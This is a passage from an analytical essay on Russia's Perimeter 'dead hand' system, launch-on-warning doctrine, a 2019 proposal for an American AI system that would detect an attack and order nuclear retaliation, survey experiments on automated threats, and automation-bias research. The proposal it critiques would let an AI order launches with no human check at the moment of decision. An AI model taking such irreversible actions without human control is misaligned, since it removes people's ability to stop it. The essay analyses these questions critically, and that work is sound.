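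Podvig describes a different policy. In the late 1960s a high-level commission considered launch on warning, but the government chose to ride out an attack before retaliating. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. Soviet radars, which stood on or near Soviet territory, would have detected the warheads too late to leave much time for a decision, and satellites would not have helped much. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to move towards launch from under attack, in which the launch order was supposed to wait until the first warheads had exploded, but the missiles would leave before the attack was over.

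Korobushin remembered it differently, telling Hines and colleagues that the main objective had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, an order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, nearly three minutes would remain. He said the forces were preparing only for what Russians call an *otvetno-vstrechnyi* or "retaliatory-meeting" strike, and asked why else they would have spent billions of rubles on such a system.

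Western writers usually translate that term as launch on warning. Khromov maintained that this was a mistake and that the term meant launch from under attack, which would bring Korobushin closer to Podvig's view. But under either translation, Korobushin's arithmetic still shows the missiles leaving before anything lands. His rhetorical question is weaker evidence for launch on warning, since a force that hopes to launch during an attack also needs fast communications.

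Other evidence on launch on warning is mixed. According to Burr and Savranskaya's summary, the BDM witnesses said that defence leaders came to put more emphasis on it, although Alexei Kosygin, prime minister until 1980, had opposed it so strongly that he forbade discussion of it. The 2001 chapter in Podvig's own book named it among the main Soviet options. Even in 2025, Podvig accepted that the command system technically allowed it, but thought that using it would have been extremely risky. I suspect the accounts differ because the Rocket Forces trained for the fastest response while the political leadership kept the right to wait, but no published Soviet war plan confirms this.

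The dispute affects how to interpret the best-known Russian alarm. In January 1995 radar crews tracked an unidentified rocket that turned out to be a Norwegian research vehicle. Blair (1997) wrote that they needed about eight minutes to rule out a threat, only a few minutes short of the deadline for responding to an attack. If Russia was relying on launch on warning, it came within minutes of a decision to fire. If it still followed the rules that Podvig describes, the decision was whether to send the preliminary authorisation, and the launch order would have had to wait for actual explosions.

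Perimeter's value as a restraint depends on the same question. Suppose Podvig is right and, because of hardened silos and reserve command posts, waiting would have lowered the chance of retaliation by only 20 percentage points. By the earlier formula, a leader should then fire early only if the warning seems more than about 83 percent likely to be real. A backup that cuts the loss to 7 points raises this threshold to 93 percent, a useful gain but much smaller than the rise from 63 percent with a fragile network. Soviet leaders had also adopted ride-out more than ten years before Perimeter went on duty, so the system cannot be why they first chose to wait, though it may have made the policy more credible.

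If Yarynich and Korobushin are right, there was much more pressure for the command missiles to relieve. Yet Korobushin, who knew about these missiles, still described forces preparing only for the fast response. The backup may have reassured leaders, but nothing in his account indicates that it changed the plans.

Russia's recent doctrine raises a similar difficulty. According to Podvig, the 2020 version lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the grounds for using nuclear weapons, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. He suspects that the wording is partly meant to keep an attacker guessing, and that the procedures have not changed. Still, in 2020 Russia openly reserved the right to fire early while it was spending heavily on its ability to retaliate late, with purchases for Kosvinsky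 Kamen peaking that year.

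## Arguments and experiments on automating retaliation

Western writers cite Perimeter to argue that automation secures retaliation when warning is short, spares leaders a rushed decision, and makes nuclear threats easier to believe. These benefits require different kinds of system. A system that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating may help a leader to hold back, but it doesn't make a threat more believable if the enemy doesn't know the system exists.

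### An American dead hand

In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need a system of its own. They began by arguing that the time to respond to an attack has shrunk. Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, while land-based missiles need about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. Hypersonic cruise missiles might cut this to six minutes, and stealthy cruise missiles can fly low, roundabout routes that radar may miss.

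Their next premise was that newer radios and computers would not help enough, because somebody would still have to detect the attack, decide on a response and direct the forces before the command network failed. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, a reply to critics that October, Lowther (2019) argued that even a modernised network might not survive hypersonic weapons, cyber operations and electromagnetic pulse.

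The two men then considered three remedies that need no AI, and found drawbacks in all of them:

- The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack and decide on a response afterwards. This might require missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos, and it would mean accepting many American deaths.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, which they called antithetical to American values.
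- It could place missiles close to Russia and China, so that those governments faced equally short warning and had a reason to negotiate. One refusal would turn this into an arms race.

Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a fitting response from those the president had approved in advance, and give the order. Lowther later described this as changing the sequence from "detect, decide, direct" to "decide, detect, direct".

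O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejected the claim that new Russian weapons had shortened warning time. The Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives the president more time, although its target is harder to predict. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but cannot reach an inland command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast do endanger Washington, but they have done so for decades. O'Brien thought Russia had built the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

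This is a better answer to the claim about intercontinental weapons than to the one about a hypersonic missile fired from nearby, where six minutes may be realistic. The proposal's faster decisions also don't help against a stealthy missile that no sensor detects, because the AI has nothing to respond to. Perimeter avoids this problem by detecting explosions.

O'Brien also listed cheaper remedies, including mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and sealed instructions aboard missile submarines for use if the government is gone. In a commentary for CSIS, a Washington research institute, critics accepted that the problem might be real but rejected the proposed solution. The head of the Pentagon's AI centre was also sceptical. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described the idea as giving AI control over the launch button.

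Lowther complained that critics had attacked a straw man, since AI was only one of four options and the title was meant to draw readers. He also objected that they expected perfection from machines but not from people, who suffer from stress and groupthink. The United States had avoided nuclear mistakes through layers of security, he wrote, and an AI system would need layers too. His point about human error is fair, but many of the existing layers consist of people checking a warning before anyone acts on it, and "decide, detect, direct" removes the president's check at that stage. Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject in March 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks.

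### Why the restraint argument does not carry over

Yarynich's claim that Perimeter lets a leader wait depends on the crew acting only after nuclear explosions. Lowther and McGiffin's system, once someone switched it on, could fire while the suspected missiles were still in the air, so it would not let the president wait in the same way. The president would not have to decide within six minutes, but a false alarm could lead straight to a launch. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that their system would go well beyond Perimeter, which they called a "dead man" switch, because theirs would assess the incoming threat itself.

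Their AI option is therefore an automatic form of launch on warning. The first of their other options, a force that can absorb an attack and retaliate later, is much closer to the thinking behind Perimeter. It also addresses short warning times more directly, because a government that can still retaliate after an attack loses less by waiting.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, makes the related prediction that the more confident nuclear states are that they can retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways. This may explain why Russia sees the case for automation differently. According to its programme notes, ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discusses why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States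 does not.

### Tying a leader's hands

The third claim comes from bargaining theory. A nuclear-armed country may assume that a threat against it is a bluff, because carrying out the threat would invite the destruction of the country that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it and can still swerve.

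An automatic launch system could serve the same purpose, because the leader could no longer back down and the enemy would gain nothing by testing the leader's nerve. But this argument assumes that the owner has clearly told the other side about the system, according to a War on the Rocks article that discusses Schelling's "little black box".

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not have strengthened the Soviet position by visibly tying its leaders' hands. The hand-tying argument fits Belyakov's neglected 1985 proposal much better, because his plan included notifying the adversary.

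### Testing an automatic threat on voters and politicians

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the theory with three survey experiments in Britain. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

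One version of the threat left the final decision to Putin. In the other, Putin announced that a computer would make the final decision, and that AI would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the second they also confirmed that the system was on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should join in crossing it.

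The first study, in September 2023, recruited 800 members of the public. Automation raised their average estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed defying the threat from 10.9 to 20 percent, though 42 to 47 percent supported defying it, depending on the version. Respondents also thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely under automation. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make people feel more threatened and more willing to pay for defence, but they found no significant change, perhaps because any nuclear threat already alarms people so much that a survey can't detect a further increase.

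The automated version was strongly worded, given that a real system might include an override. In February 2024 the researchers therefore repeated the experiment on about 1,060 people without the sentences about who would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament. Because the sample was so small, the researchers showed each MP both versions in random order. Support for defying Russia was about nine points lower under automation, equivalent to roughly ten MPs. But the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, and they did not think accidents were significantly more likely under automation.

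This result is hard to reconcile with the theory that automation works by making the threat more believable, because the MPs became more willing to back down without believing the threat any more. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make retreat easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. Showing every MP both versions may also have encouraged some to treat them differently, though the researchers cite work defending the method.

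None of the three studies tested a system like Perimeter:

| | Perimeter in automated mode | The 2019 American proposal | The threat in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership | Signs of an incoming attack | Signs of NATO military action |
| Last human decision | The crew's | The president's, in advance | Putin's, in advance |
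| Does the adversary know? | Not officially until 1999 | It must, for deterrence to work | Yes, Putin announces it |
| Purpose | Retaliation | Retaliation | Protecting an invasion |

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) published that August, called Perimeter "a fundamentally defensive system". Their research paper is less careful, classing Perimeter as delegation to officers in one place and as a doomsday machine in another. It also suggests that coercive advantage may lead countries to automate "just as the Soviets did", but the Soviet Union's reason was fear of losing its leaders.

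The experiment also removed the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that the machine is on, because respondents learned this from their own intelligence services. A real government would not share the source code, in case the enemy found a weakness, and if automation brings an advantage, governments have a reason to pretend they have automated. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat may work even if the target only suspects that it is real. They describe the changes in opinion as meaningful but modest, which seems right.

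### What a person in the sequence adds

Podvig doubts that a human operator at a reserve command post is a safeguard, though supporters and critics of automation both tend to assume that human operators are. If the plan is to launch when certain conditions are met, he sees little difference between an officer deep in a mountain who turns a key when a red light comes on and a wire that carries the signal from the light to the lock.

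An officer can do more than an automatic link only if he knows something the instruments do not register and feels free to act on it. In the earlier example of a warhead exploding by accident at a storage site, a crew that had just heard that the crisis was easing might suspect an accident and wait, but a crew with no outside news, trained to act whenever the conditions hold, probably would not.

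Podvig thinks automation is more dangerous at an earlier stage, when officers assess early-warning data and, in the Russian system, when leaders issue the preliminary command. Machines already do part of this work. The best-known case of human judgement at this stage occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, treated the report as an error. Podvig warns that the story is more complicated than people usually think, but he counts it, like the false order of the mid-1970s, as an example of operators acting sensibly.

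His argument is strongest for a country that may fire before any enemy warhead lands, because a mistaken assessment can then lead directly to a launch. Under the Soviet rules he describes, the crew and its sensors could still prevent a false warning from causing a launch, so their quality matters even if the greater danger lies elsewhere.

The worry about early warning partly concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured this bias in May 2025 among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadet could change the answer. The paper compared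 the cadets' results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages are of all such rounds, including those in which the advice was correct. For wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also much better at the practice task and knew more about AI, and the study cannot show which difference mattered.

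Cadets also failed to switch to correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and the public in 45.1 percent. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, but the figures probably exaggerate distrust. The number of trials suggests that they include cases where people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Ignoring a machine can be deadly, however. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification.

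Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Students sorting pictures of aircraft face a very different task from officers judging a nuclear attack, but this result is relevant to early warning. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is usually sensible, but operators of a nuclear warning system would be given the same assurance and might go years without seeing it fail. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

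### Fixed rules and learned ones

Perimeter has so few conditions that an engineer can examine how each might be true without an attack and what could make several true together, as in the storage-site example. A machine-learning system infers its own rules from examples, and even its designers may not be able to state them. Schwartz and Horowitz note that such a system may make errors that a system with hand-written rules would be less likely to make. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, likewise regards some of the risks as inherent in machine learning.

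An automated retaliation system would also lack examples to learn from. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but cannot learn nuclear war that way. O'Brien added that Go players can see every piece on the board, whereas an enemy will feed false data to sensors before a war and destroy them once it starts. His further claim that automated systems struggle even with clear data is less convincing now, because AI has advanced greatly since 2019, as Lowther expected. But AI still has no record of real nuclear attacks to learn from.

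AI could still improve early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. O'Brien also favours AI as an aid to analysts. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and unloading in Cuba, but nobody connected them until January 1963, after the missile crisis.

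Reducing false alarms does not necessarily make it safe to act on an alarm without a person. The earlier illustration assumed one real attack per 1,000 years and one convincing false alarm per 50 years. For 95 percent of alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false alarms to about one in 19,000 years. No peacetime trial could confirm such a rate, and simulations would help only if their false alarms resembled those that occur in practice.

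Even a correctly detected launch still has to be interpreted. Agahi points out that this requires political and military context, which AI may lack. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI could flood the people who receive its analysis with information during a crisis and reinforce their blind spots.

### Promises of human control

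The Washington Times (2024) reported concern in August 2024 that China's refusal to accept limits on AI in nuclear weapons might point to plans for an automatic response system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes a November 2024 meeting in Lima at which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement is not legally binding. Britain and France have also made some public commitment to human control, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, but Russia has not.

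American officers have promised to leave nuclear decisions to humans while planning to use more AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making, but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", TechSpot reported.

Perimeter shows how much such wording leaves open. The system would comply in automated mode, since the crew decides whether to launch. In the automatic mode that Khalin describes, a government could still say that a human had decided, because the leader chose the mode. The president in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal would also have decided, perhaps months before the attack. A useful commitment would have to specify when a human must decide and what that person must know at the time. The Lima wording also covers only the launch, not the early-warning assessments that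 worry Podvig.

In November 2026 the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* called for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Schwartz and Horowitz want a legally binding ban on automated launch that covers more nuclear powers and that each signatory also writes into its own law. Russia would then presumably have to remove or disable any automatic setting at Kosvinsky Kamen. Foreign inspectors could hardly confirm this, since the difference may be a switch or a few lines of code, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that verification may be impossible. They argue that a formal promise would still make the consequences of cheating more serious, and that governments could threaten sanctions in advance against anyone caught building such a system.

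They also advise nuclear powers to make their retaliatory forces more secure, so that fear of decapitation gives them less reason to automate. The reasoning about motives is sound, but Russia already had a command post at Kosvinsky Kamen built to withstand a direct nuclear strike, and by Khalin's account the upgraded system can still run in automatic mode.
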